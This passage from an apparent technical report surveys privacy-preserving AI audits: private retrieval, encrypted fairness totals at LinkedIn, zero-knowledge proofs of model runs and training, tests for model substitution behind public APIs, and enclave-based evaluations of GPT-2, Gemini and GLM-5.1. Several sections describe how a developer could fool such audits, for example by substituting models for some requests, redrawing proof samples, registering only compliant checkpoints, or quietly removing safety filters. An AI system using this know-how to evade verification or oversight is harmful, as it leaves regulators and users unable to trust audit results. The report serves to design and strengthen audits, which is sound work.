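Each reply decrypts to a whole column of the table, so the regulator can learn more than the answers it chose, although Godinot and colleagues say that it learns nothing else. In a 128 MiB table, a column holds about 80 KB, enough for 80 chatbot answers of a kilobyte each. With small tables, the regulator can work out every answer from the digest alone. A table of 2,000 yes-or-no answers needs only 45 columns, and each row of the digest provides a thousand or more equations for 45 unknowns. de Castro and Lee designed their scheme for uses such as checking whether a password appears in a list of leaked ones, where hiding the query matters more than hiding the list. A lender might not mind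 revealing 2,000 decisions instead of 400, but a chatbot developer worried about distillation would need a scheme that protects both the regulator's choices and the developer's other answers.

An ordinary commitment to each of the 2,000 answers would prevent much of the same manipulation. The developer would learn which 400 counted only after it could no longer change them, and the other 1,600 would stay hidden from the regulator. With private retrieval, the developer never learns the choice, so the regulator can reuse the same canaries next year.

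### LinkedIn's encrypted totals

R²esPIR assumes that the regulator knows which group each test case belongs to. LinkedIn, by contrast, has its models' scores for real members but knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, who volunteered it in a survey. For the rest, Osoba and colleagues, who built LinkedIn's measurement system, estimate the probability of each race or ethnicity from the member's surname and postal area, using census tables.

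Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and people in group B are three times as likely as people in group A to live in a certain area. For someone with that surname in that area, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for B. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.8, gives probabilities of one third for A and two thirds for B. The real system uses six categories and never assigns a member to just one.

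Each member then counts towards every group's average in proportion to the probability that they belong to that group. If three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to group A, and outcomes of 1, 1 and 0, group A's average is (0.9 + 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.93. Group B's average uses the remaining probabilities and is (0.1 + 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9), or 0.4.

A testing team holds the probabilities and a product team holds the outcomes. To combine them, the teams need to match members without showing each other their lists. They use a form of encryption that gives the same result whichever team's key is applied first. In a toy version, suppose a member's number is 5, the teams' secret keys are 3 and 7, and encrypting means raising the number to the power of the key and keeping the remainder after division by 23. Applying key 3 first turns 5 into 10 and then 14,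 while applying key 7 first turns it into 17 and then 14. The teams can therefore match the member by comparing the 14s, without showing each other the 5.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. The testing team encrypts its member numbers and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its original table.
2. The product team adds its own layer of encryption to the member numbers, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
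3. The product team encrypts its own member numbers and outcomes and sends those too.
4. The testing team adds its layer to the product team's member numbers, matches the two tables and deletes the numbers.
5. It decrypts the probabilities, multiplies each encrypted outcome by them and adds up the results for each group.
6. The product team decrypts the totals.

The outcomes are encrypted with Paillier's scheme, which allows exactly the additions and multiplications by known numbers that step 5 requires. It can't divide, compare numbers or handle fractions, so Osoba and colleagues work around these limits.

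They avoid fractions by scaling everything to whole numbers. In the example, the weights for group A become 9, 5 and 1, so the encrypted totals are 14 for the top of the fraction and 15 for the bottom. To hide these totals, the testing team multiplies both by the same random number, say 7. The product team then decrypts 98 and 105 and divides them to get 0.93. But the product team can often recover the exact totals. Here, the largest number that divides both 98 and 105 is 7, and dividing by it easily gives 14 and 15. This works whenever the totals have no common factor other than 1, which is true of about 61% of random pairs of whole numbers.

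The product team already has the scores, so it makes any comparisons, such as whether a score was above a threshold, before it encrypts. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the testing team draws 1,000 random samples from the matched rows, with repeats allowed, and calculates encrypted totals for each. This multiplies the work by 1,000, but many computers can share it.

### Differential privacy

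Encryption doesn't stop the product team from measuring a group twice, leaving out one member the second time, and comparing the exact totals to learn about that member. Differential privacy, which P2NIA also uses, limits such inferences by adding random noise. Formally, a procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two sets of data *x* and *x*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results *S*,

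P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × P(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*)

This ε measures privacy and has nothing to do with the limit on the fairness gap.

LinkedIn adds noise only to the survey answers, not to the published totals. It keeps each member's reported category with probability *e*<sup>ε</sup>/(*e*<sup>ε</sup> + 5) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. With LinkedIn's ε of 4.5, it replaces about 5% of the answers. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak protection by itself, since a noisy answer can be about 90 times as likely under one reported category as under another. To prevent comparisons between the totals for nearly identical groups, LinkedIn relies on minimum group sizes, legal approval and a ban on certain measurements.

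Adding noise to the results instead usually reduces accuracy much less. *Lomas* (2024) describes a platform from Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office that adds such noise when approved researchers run programs on confidential government data. In the earlier example of 200 women, reversing a quarter of the loan decisions at random raised the standard error of their approval rate from 3.2 to 6.9 percentage points. Adding noise to the total number of approvals, with the same ε, would raise it only to about 3.3 points. But someone has to hold the true data and be trusted to add the noise. In LinkedIn's system, the testing team could add the noise to the encrypted totals before the product team decrypts them.

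### The production measurements

Osoba and colleagues first checked the encrypted calculation on artificial data with known answers, and the results were accurate to within 0.0003. They then measured two ranking systems in use at LinkedIn.

One system ranks members. The test looked for pairs of consecutively ranked members from different groups in which the lower-ranked one turned out to be the better match, which would suggest that the ranking had favoured the higher-ranked member's group. To get enough pairs, the researchers combined the six categories into two: Black, Hispanic and Native American members, and everyone else. They found no statistically significant bias in the top six ranks.

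The other system recommends items to members, and the test checked whether some groups got worse recommendations. The confidence intervals of all six groups overlapped, so LinkedIn rated the bias as low. However, every group's average was below 80% of the average for all users. The people tested therefore differed from the system's users as a whole, probably because LinkedIn had to exclude members abroad and in some US states.

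These findings are weaker evidence of fairness than they may seem. Uncertain probabilities shrink the measured gaps. If every member had a 50% chance of belonging to each of two groups, the groups' averages would be identical however differently the system treated them. Checking whether intervals overlap can also miss significant differences. For example, averages of 0.50 and 0.53, each accurate to within 0.02, have overlapping intervals, although the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

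### If one party were a regulator

The encryption protects members' privacy by making it harder for employees to connect members with their estimated race. But both teams work for LinkedIn, which controls both sets of data, both programs and the published result, so the system gives an outsider no independent evidence that the measurements are accurate.

A regulator could take over the testing team's role, but several protections that work inside one company would be less reliable. The product team can't confirm that the testing team has deleted its original table. A regulator that kept a copy could recognise its own encrypted probabilities when they came back, and so learn which members were in the test. It could also give one member a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, making the total equal to that member's outcome. The developer could supply false outcomes or misreport the decrypted totals,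 and the regulator would see only ciphertexts.

The law also affects who can hold the demographic data. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked with the job site InfoJobs on a system for monitoring hiring software in Europe. The EU's AI Act lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias during development, but this exception doesn't cover monitoring after release. Companies must then rely on consent under data protection law, and applicants may not feel free to refuse an employer. The researchers therefore have an independent third party ask applicants for the data only after they have heard the outcome of their application.

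*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) explains how a third party and an employer can use such data without either being able to read it. The third party splits each applicant's answer into two secret shares and gives one to the employer. Together they can calculate the difference between the groups' average outcomes. The estimates will still be poor if few applicants answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that voluntary schemes need high response rates and that each additional organisation holding the data adds a security risk.

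Calculating totals across organisations is practical. He et al. cite the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which uses secure multi-party computation to measure pay gaps by sex and race without revealing any party's private data. The engineering may be harder than the cryptography. At LinkedIn, testing and debugging the two-party system cost at least ten times as much as it would have for a comparable system run by one party.

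### Which audit questions fit

These methods suit questions that the developer can answer by running its model normally, followed by a lookup or a sum:

| What the regulator wants to know | Does a lookup or a sum suffice? |
|---|---|
| Approval or error rates on an agreed set of cases | Yes, by retrieving a hidden subset |
| A fairness gap among real customers, when someone else holds the demographic data | Yes, by adding encrypted totals |
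| How many documents on a secret list are in the training data | Partly. Matching encrypted identifiers can count exact copies but not paraphrases |
| Whether a model refuses secret weapons requests | No. The developer has to read a request to run the model on it unencrypted |
| How a model responds to follow-up questions that depend on its earlier answers | No. The developer has to produce every answer before the regulator retrieves any |
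| Whether a model's activations show a hidden objective | No, unless the developer can reduce the analysis to an agreed list of scores |

These methods work well for comparing training checkpoints, provided the questions aren't secret. A developer could run 20 checkpoints on the same agreed set of questions and commit to a table of answers for each. The regulator could then track how an approval gap changes during training, with little more computation than it takes to run the 20 checkpoints. But neither R²esPIR nor LinkedIn's system can show that a table of answers came from a particular checkpoint, or even from a real model.

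## Proving which model was tested

An audit that protects both sides' secrets can still test the wrong model. The regulator therefore needs evidence that the answers came from the checkpoint the developer committed to, and that customers use that checkpoint too. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the answers came from the committed checkpoint. Showing that customers use it is harder, because the public service keeps changing after the audit.

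### How a proof checks hidden weights

A hash commits the developer to a specific set of weights, but it can't be used in calculations. For a proof, the developer instead uses a polynomial commitment, which involves writing the weights as a polynomial and committing to it. The developer can later prove the polynomial's value at any point.

The lender's small scoring formula from the Paillier example shows how this works. The secret weights are 2 and 3, the test applicant's details are 3 and 4, and the lender claims a score of 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 18.

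1. The lender writes its weights as *W*(*t*) = 2 + *t*, which equals 2 at *t* = 0 and 3 at *t* = 1, and commits to this formula. The regulator writes the applicant's details as *X*(*t*) = 3 + *t*.
2. The lender multiplies the two formulas and sends the product, 6 + 5*t* + *t*².
3. The regulator checks that the product's values at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 12, add up to 18.
4. The regulator picks a random number, say 10, and puts it into the product to get 156.
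5. The regulator calculates *X*(10) = 13, and the lender proves from its commitment that *W*(10) = 12. Since 12 × 13 = 156, the regulator accepts the score.

To claim a score of 19, the lender would have to send a false product, such as 6 + 6*t* + *t*². At *t* = 10 this gives 166, so the regulator would reject it. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two points, and real systems choose the random number from so many possibilities that a false claim practically never passes. The method, called sumcheck, also works on long lists. A sum of 8 million products takes only 23 rounds of such questions.

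This version would reveal the weights, because anyone can divide 6 + 5*t* + *t*² by 3 + *t* to get 2 + *t*. In a zero-knowledge version, the lender masks the product with random numbers and proves that *W*(10) fits without revealing its value.

A language model consists mostly of weighted sums, so the developer can prove a whole run by working backwards from the output. Each step replaces a claim about one layer's output with a claim about that layer's weights, which the regulator can check against the commitment, and a claim about the previous layer's output. The last claim is about the question given to the model, which the regulator knows. For functions that aren't weighted sums, such as softmax, the developer proves that the function's inputs and outputs match entries in public tables of rounded values.

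Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) build an audit from these checks in *zkLLMPoT*. The regulator chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to its weights before receiving the regulator's questions, then returns a score with a proof.

| | Can the regulator see it? |
|---|---|
| Architecture, such as the number and width of the layers | Yes |
| Questions, scoring rule and score | Yes |
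| Weights and activations | No, only commitments to them |
| Training data | No, and the proof doesn't cover it |

The regulator checks that the layers link up, that the revealed values match the commitments, and that the score is in range. It doesn't need the developer's computers or any special hardware. The developer sees the questions, as in Luck and colleagues' method, so each audit needs new ones.

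### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of proving how a model was trained and then proving audit results about it. In its system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to every training example before training begins. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the examples, because a developer that chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour. The developer then proves that it carried out each training step correctly and commits to the final weights.

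Anyone can later send the developer a program that calculates something from the data or the weights. The developer returns the result and a proof that it ran the program on the committed files. This resembles remote execution with approval, except that the developer cannot load different data or falsify the result.

The researchers tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, and on a film recommender with about a million. They estimated the costs from cloud prices:

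| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film unfairly low? (accurate to within 5 percentage points) | $0.42 |
| The same question, accurate to within 1 point | $10.59 |
| Do any of 1,020 training images resemble a copyright holder's image? | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the training had been different? | $8,456 |

The last audit is expensive because the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs. For the image classifier, proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, but checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. Adapting an existing classifier to new images, with proofs, cost as little as $282 if the developer accepted slightly lower accuracy.

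ZkAudit's version of the polynomial commitment also depends on a secret number, and anyone who knew it could forge proofs. More than 75 participants jointly generated the number, and the proofs are secure if at least one of them deleted their part. A regulator could instead choose a slightly different commitment that needs no secret but makes the proofs larger.

### Proofs for language models

Early systems for proving a model's run were either slow or limited to one kind of model. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) report in *ZKTorch* that a general-purpose system could take hundreds of hours to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B. Their system breaks a model into standard operations, each with an efficient proof, and covers 61 common types of layer. It then merges these proofs into one. Doing this in parallel made proving up to six times as fast.

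Liang and colleagues' system proves only how a finished checkpoint scores, not how it was trained, so proving time doesn't depend on the length of training. For a text of 512 tokens on an A100, they report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The developer also has to commit to the weights, which takes about two minutes per billion weights, but it can reuse that commitment in later audits.

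At 131 seconds each, 1,000 questions would take 36 GPU-hours, or about $110 at $3 per hour. But Liang and colleagues estimated proof times by timing separate operations, such as matrix multiplication and softmax, on artificial data of the right dimensions, and adding up the times according to how often each model uses each operation. They didn't time a complete proof for any real model. For the comparison across model sizes, they estimated some of the operation times from measurements at other sizes. A full audit would also need a demonstration that the operations work together on a trained model, with all the steps that hide its weights.

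Two systems published in November have proved runs of complete models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that the model produced a given response. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a rival system and describes both systems in detail. FlashProve has run on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them for each token.

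| | zkLLMPoT | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the largest model | 13 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion |
| Tokens per proof | 512 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Proving time on one GPU | 131 seconds | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 |
| Complete model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the weights? | Yes, by design | No | Yes |

At FlashProve's speed, proofs for 1,000 questions would take about 2.6 GPU-hours and cost around $8. By the earlier estimate, running a model of that size on 1,000 encrypted prompts only an eighth as long would cost about $4,000. Proofs are cheaper partly because the developer works with unencrypted numbers and needs only the weights each token uses.

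Proving a long answer is also much easier than generating one under encryption. The developer generates the answer normally, then proves the whole text in one pass. FlashProve's standard proof covers only the most probable next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and doesn't show that the model would have chosen exactly those words. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop.

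Each of Sable's proofs reveals some information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. The system therefore suits open models better than secret ones. FlashProve hides the weights, and its designers have a computer-checked proof that its protocol is secure. That proof doesn't cover the program that implements the protocol, which they have only tested.

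Even a perfect proof of which model was tested doesn't show that the test questions were good. Liang and colleagues mainly score a model by its loss on a given text, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. If the model gives two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or 2.08. A regulator could write a refusal to each of its requests for weapons instructions and require a low loss on those refusals. But a model might pass this test and still give the instructions after its opening refusal, and a safe model might fail because it phrases its refusals differently.

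### Proving a rounded copy

These systems also prove results for a converted version of the model, not the version most developers run. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers at nearly every step, and the rounding can change with the chip, the software and the number of questions in a batch. Cryptographic proofs need exact rules, so developers first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic.

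The conversion changes some answers. Solberg found that the two versions of a 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token 86.3% of the time on standard passages of text. For FlashProve, the two versions disagreed 6.8% of the time on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If a reply had an independent 6.8% chance of diverging at each token, 24% of 20-token replies would match completely. Real replies may match more often, since models tend to predict their own writing better than other text.

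Average scores can be similar even when individual words differ. On two other models, Solberg's conversion lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics by at most 1.7 percentage points. A regulator could allow a margin for this drop, as with encrypted audits.

The developer can avoid the problem by selling the whole-number version. Solberg built software to serve this version and found that it was as fast as a common 8-bit version for a single user. With 32 users at once, it generated text at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process their prompts.

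*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the floating-point run itself. The developer records intermediate results while answering a customer, then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within normal rounding error. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, *k* samples catch an error with probability 1 − (1 − σ)<sup>*k*</sup>. For example, if 10% is wrong, 44 samples would catch an error 99% of the time.

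In practice Song needs many more samples, because a developer that draws them itself can keep redrawing until it gets a set that misses the errors. The default of 315 samples guards against 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, but only if at least half of the computation is wrong. A developer could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 samples and makes proving take 6.6 times as much work. Far fewer samples are enough if someone else, such as a regulator, supplies the random numbers. The system is at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that it hides the weights is unfinished.

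### Proving the training history

A proof about a finished checkpoint doesn't show how the developer trained it. Regulators may want to know whether the training data included certain medical records, or whether an intermediate checkpoint they are about to test is genuine.

ZkAudit has the developer prove every training step, which is too expensive for large language models. At FlashProve's speed, just running a model with proofs over 10 trillion tokens of training data would take 25 million GPU-hours and cost about $75 million. The developer would also have to prove the weight updates, which need more precise arithmetic.

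*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol that needs less computation. The developer gives a verifier its training data in order, its training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier reruns the training between some neighbouring checkpoints and compares the results. For the other intervals, it relies on the fact that models briefly memorise the data they were just trained on. If the developer used a batch of text between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict that text unusually well, which the verifier can test without repeating the training.

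The memory test is better at confirming that the developer used the claimed data than at showing that it used nothing else. Rerunning an interval can expose extra data, but only data added in that interval. If a developer secretly added data in 50 of 1,000 intervals, a verifier who reran 10 at random would have about a 40% chance of exposing it. If the developer added data in only one interval, the chance would be 1%.

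The protocol also requires the developer to show its checkpoints and data to the verifier, which most developers want to avoid. In later proposals, including the hashed snapshots that Reuel and colleagues discuss, the developer sends an independent body only a commitment to each checkpoint as the model trains. The body records the date but can't read the checkpoint. The developer can't invent a false training history afterwards, because it would have had to commit to the false checkpoints during training.

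The independent body can then pick a few intervals at random, and the developer can prove in zero knowledge that training on the committed data leads from one checkpoint to the next. Proving 100 steps out of a million would take a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to prove them all, but would almost certainly miss a small change in one of the other steps. Registered checkpoints would also help with the checkpoint evaluations Apollo Research proposes, because an evaluator could confirm that a checkpoint comes from the claimed stage of training.

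Registration doesn't show that the history is complete. A developer could train two models and register only the compliant one, so someone still has to check that the model on sale is the last in the registered series. A proof about the committed data also doesn't show how that data was made. A developer could train one model on pirated books, have it write millions of summaries, and train a second model on those. It could then truthfully prove that the second model's training data contains no pirated book. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit can't detect tampering that happens before the developer commits to the data. When training starts from an existing model, as in their image tests, the proof doesn't cover that model's training data.

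### Checking the public service

Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof ties an output to the committed weights, but not to any outside reference model. The regulator still has to find out whether customers get answers from those weights.

Attaching a proof to every reply would take too much computing for a developer with millions of customers. Song reports that a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system needs to read the same text. Proving only one reply in 1,000 would add less than 10% to the developer's computing.

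The regulator should choose which replies to check, and only after customers have received them. It could collect 300 replies through ordinary customer accounts and then demand proofs for them. If another model had written 1% of all replies, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). The service has to run the same arithmetic as the proof, or innocent rounding differences would look like cheating. The developer also needs to fix its random choices in advance, which Sable does with a number that the customer supplies.

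Several cheaper checks are available, but they give up some certainty or secrecy:

- **Partial proofs.** *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs of a random selection of layers, which the researchers have run once on a model with 70 billion weights. If a developer altered one layer out of 80 and the proof covered eight, it would have a 90% chance of escaping.
- **Opened activations.** In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the activations from a run and reveals a few that the verifier picks. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. The check assumes that different models produce noticeably different activations, and each one reveals some of them.
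- **Fingerprints.** *TOPLOC* compresses activations into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In tests, the fingerprints exposed every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. The verifier needs the weights to check them.
- **Exact repetition.** Cankaya (2026) reproduced the precise outputs of runs on four kinds of Nvidia chip, using unmodified software. This also requires the weights.

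A neutral intermediary that already held the weights could use fingerprints or exact repetition. A sealed machine could avoid the need to reveal them.

The regulator doesn't need the developer's help to compare the public service's answers with the audited model's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that sends the same prompt to the public service and to a reference model that the tester can fully access. For example, the reference model might write 99 answers, which the tester ranks together with the public answer by the probability the reference model assigns them. If the two models are the same, the public answer is equally likely to take any rank, so public answers that cluster near the bottom probably come from a different model. The prompts need to look like ordinary traffic so that the developer can't recognise a test and route it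 to the audited model.

A developer can make the comparison harder by using a substitute model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests based only on outputs still work against some of these tricks but not others. The probabilities a model assigns to its words are stronger evidence, but not every service provides them.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports better results by looking for replies to which the reference model assigns very low probability. Suppose 1% of the audited model's own replies are that improbable, compared with 30% of a substitute's. If the substitute answers one request in ten, the share rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. In 300 replies, the regulator would expect about 12 improbable ones instead of three. In real tests, the method detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, costing cents, and raised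 no false alarms on 26 honest services.

Someone still has to calculate those probabilities with the audited model. If the model is secret, the regulator could buy replies anonymously, then have the developer prove the probability its committed model assigns to them. Liang and colleagues designed their system to prove this kind of calculation. The developer could read the replies by then but could no longer change them.

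Frequent updates make all of these comparisons harder. A statistical test can show that the public model has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous. Honest services may run the same weights at different precision or with different settings, so the test has to tolerate some variation, which makes it easier for a dishonest service to substitute a different model undetected. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. A weekly test that wrongly flags an honest developer 1% of the time has a 41% chance of doing so at least once a year.

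A developer can also change the service without changing the weights, by rewriting the hidden instructions that accompany every customer's question or removing a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A commitment to the weights alone would not reveal either change, so Song's commitment also covers the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words.

A regulator could require developers to register a new commitment with every update and name the registered version in each reply. It could then have the developer prove that the new version produced the answers to a fresh set of questions. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs would cost a few dollars, probably far less than writing the questions.

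## Running the audit inside sealed hardware

An audit in a secure enclave, an area that the machine's operator can't read, can keep the developer from reading the regulator's questions or using the wrong model. Cryptographic proofs of the answers usually don't hide the questions, and a developer that runs its model on encrypted questions can still use the wrong model. The enclave can run at close to normal speed because the chip works on unencrypted numbers, but the regulator and the developer both have to trust the hardware.

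Early enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), had too little memory for a language model and needed specially written software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the AI safety institute MIRI. Newer processors can seal a whole virtual machine running ordinary software, and the sealed environment can include Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs.

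### Attestation step by step

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory.

The weapons test would then go as follows:

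1. The regulator and the developer agree on the software for the enclave, and each inspects its source code.
2. One of them starts the enclave. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the audit program, the system records its hash.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys for receiving data.
4. Each side sends the enclave a random number. It gets back a signed report, the attestation, which contains that number, the hashes and the enclave's public key.
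5. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it inspected.
6. The developer encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the regulator does the same with its 1,000 requests.
7. The enclave decrypts both, runs the model, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the keys.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing a report from an earlier, honest run. Including the public key prevents the operator from showing a genuine report from one machine while collecting the secrets on another, because only the machine that produced the report can decrypt them.

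A hash doesn't show what a program does, so Trask and colleagues recommend software that anyone can rebuild exactly from public source code. An outsider who rebuilds it should get the same hash, and a single honest outsider who gets a different one can expose a substitution. The chip's own firmware is closed, so outsiders can't check it this way, and both sides have to trust the manufacturer.

The developer's code for running its model may also be secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code, while a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations. The program would allow adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending data over a network. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains that the first code to load can't be secret, because the processor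 needs it unencrypted. It notes that a small public program can start first and then fetch the rest from encrypted storage.

An enclave can also check the weights it receives against the developer's commitment. To track how a model changes during training, the regulator could have the enclave load 20 registered checkpoints in turn and test each with the same secret questions.

### The trials with GPT-2 and Gemini

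*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The partners used GPT-2 in place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's secret test. The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

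As in remote execution, a researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock files, but here both organisations had to approve the code before sending their files to the enclave over encrypted connections. Only the researcher who proposed the evaluation received the result.

The partners report that agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Of this, transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Beers and Toner, by contrast, report that the run took under two hours.

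The trial tested whether a company and a government body could jointly approve a computation and enforce what they had agreed. It didn't test whether the method works with large models or long tests. It also didn't hide the model's architecture from the researcher, or the evaluation code from Anthropic. Most importantly, neither side risked a real secret, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial therefore missed its central goal.

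The Gemini trials did put real secrets at risk. Besides AVERI's test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran one with its own unpublished prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google had previously relied on contracts and promises not to log outside evaluators' prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

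The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source operations would have been too much work, so AVERI agreed to a test in which it couldn't inspect all the code. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but couldn't rebuild an identical copy, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and the machines were in Google's cloud. The trials are good evidence that a large developer will put a commercial model through such a test, but weaker evidence that the prompts would have stayed secret if Google had been malicious.

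Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. A regulator could reduce this work by approving one standard audit program and using it with every developer.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using enclaves for the public service as well as the audit. Their protocol has three stages:

- **Preparation:** if the model is too large for the audit enclave, the developer can have another enclave make a smaller copy by rounding the weights. That enclave signs a statement that the copy came from the original.
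- **Audit:** an enclave runs the regulator's test on the model. It publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
- **Use:** the developer serves customers from an enclave that refuses to load a model whose hash doesn't match the published record. Each customer gets a signed statement linking the answer to the audited model and its score.

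The last stage would let every customer check which model had answered. With zero-knowledge proofs, a developer could realistically do this for only a small sample of replies. To cover every reply, the developer would have to run its whole service in enclaves, which is becoming more plausible. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing enclaves to keep customers' prompts private.

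Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, storing each weight in four bits. They ran the model in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which meant they could not use a GPU, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
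| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, but most of the difference came from using CPUs. On the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by only 10%, though it doubled the cost because Amazon required a larger machine. The enclave is still affordable for a small model. Generating 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take about 30 hours and cost $12, compared with the earlier estimate of $16,000 for a similar model under homomorphic encryption.

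The lower accuracy is a problem for the preparation stage. Most of the gap arose because the GPU ran the model at higher precision and allowed longer texts. A signed statement can show that the rounded copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. An audit might find that the copy refuses 98% of weapons requests when the original refuses fewer.

### Exposing activations

Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves with GPUs might reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements found far lower overhead. In January, Brundage and colleagues still thought that enclave audits needed to become significantly more efficient to be practical for the most advanced models. By June, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain had run an enclave audit on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs.

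McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves and has an interest in promoting them. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute that copies out activations as the model runs. Its design also lets an auditor alter activations, see which specialised parts of the model process each token, and calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The auditor gets these details without receiving the weights, and controls on outgoing data limit how much of this information can leave the enclave.

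Switching on the enclave's protections (confidential mode) made GLM-5.1 take 33.4% longer to run with vllm-lens attached, but only 6.7% longer without it. Copying the activations accounts for little of this difference. To generate one token, a GPU needs hundreds of small instructions from the machine's main processor. The software normally records the whole sequence once, then replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens has to run its own code between the model's layers, and it can't do that during a replay, so the processor must send every instruction separately.

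Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own calculations, but it encrypts everything that passes between the processor and the GPU. Sending hundreds of separate instructions means paying this cost far more often. Tinfoil's timings for another model show the effect:

| | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed instructions, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
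| Separate instructions, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate instructions, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

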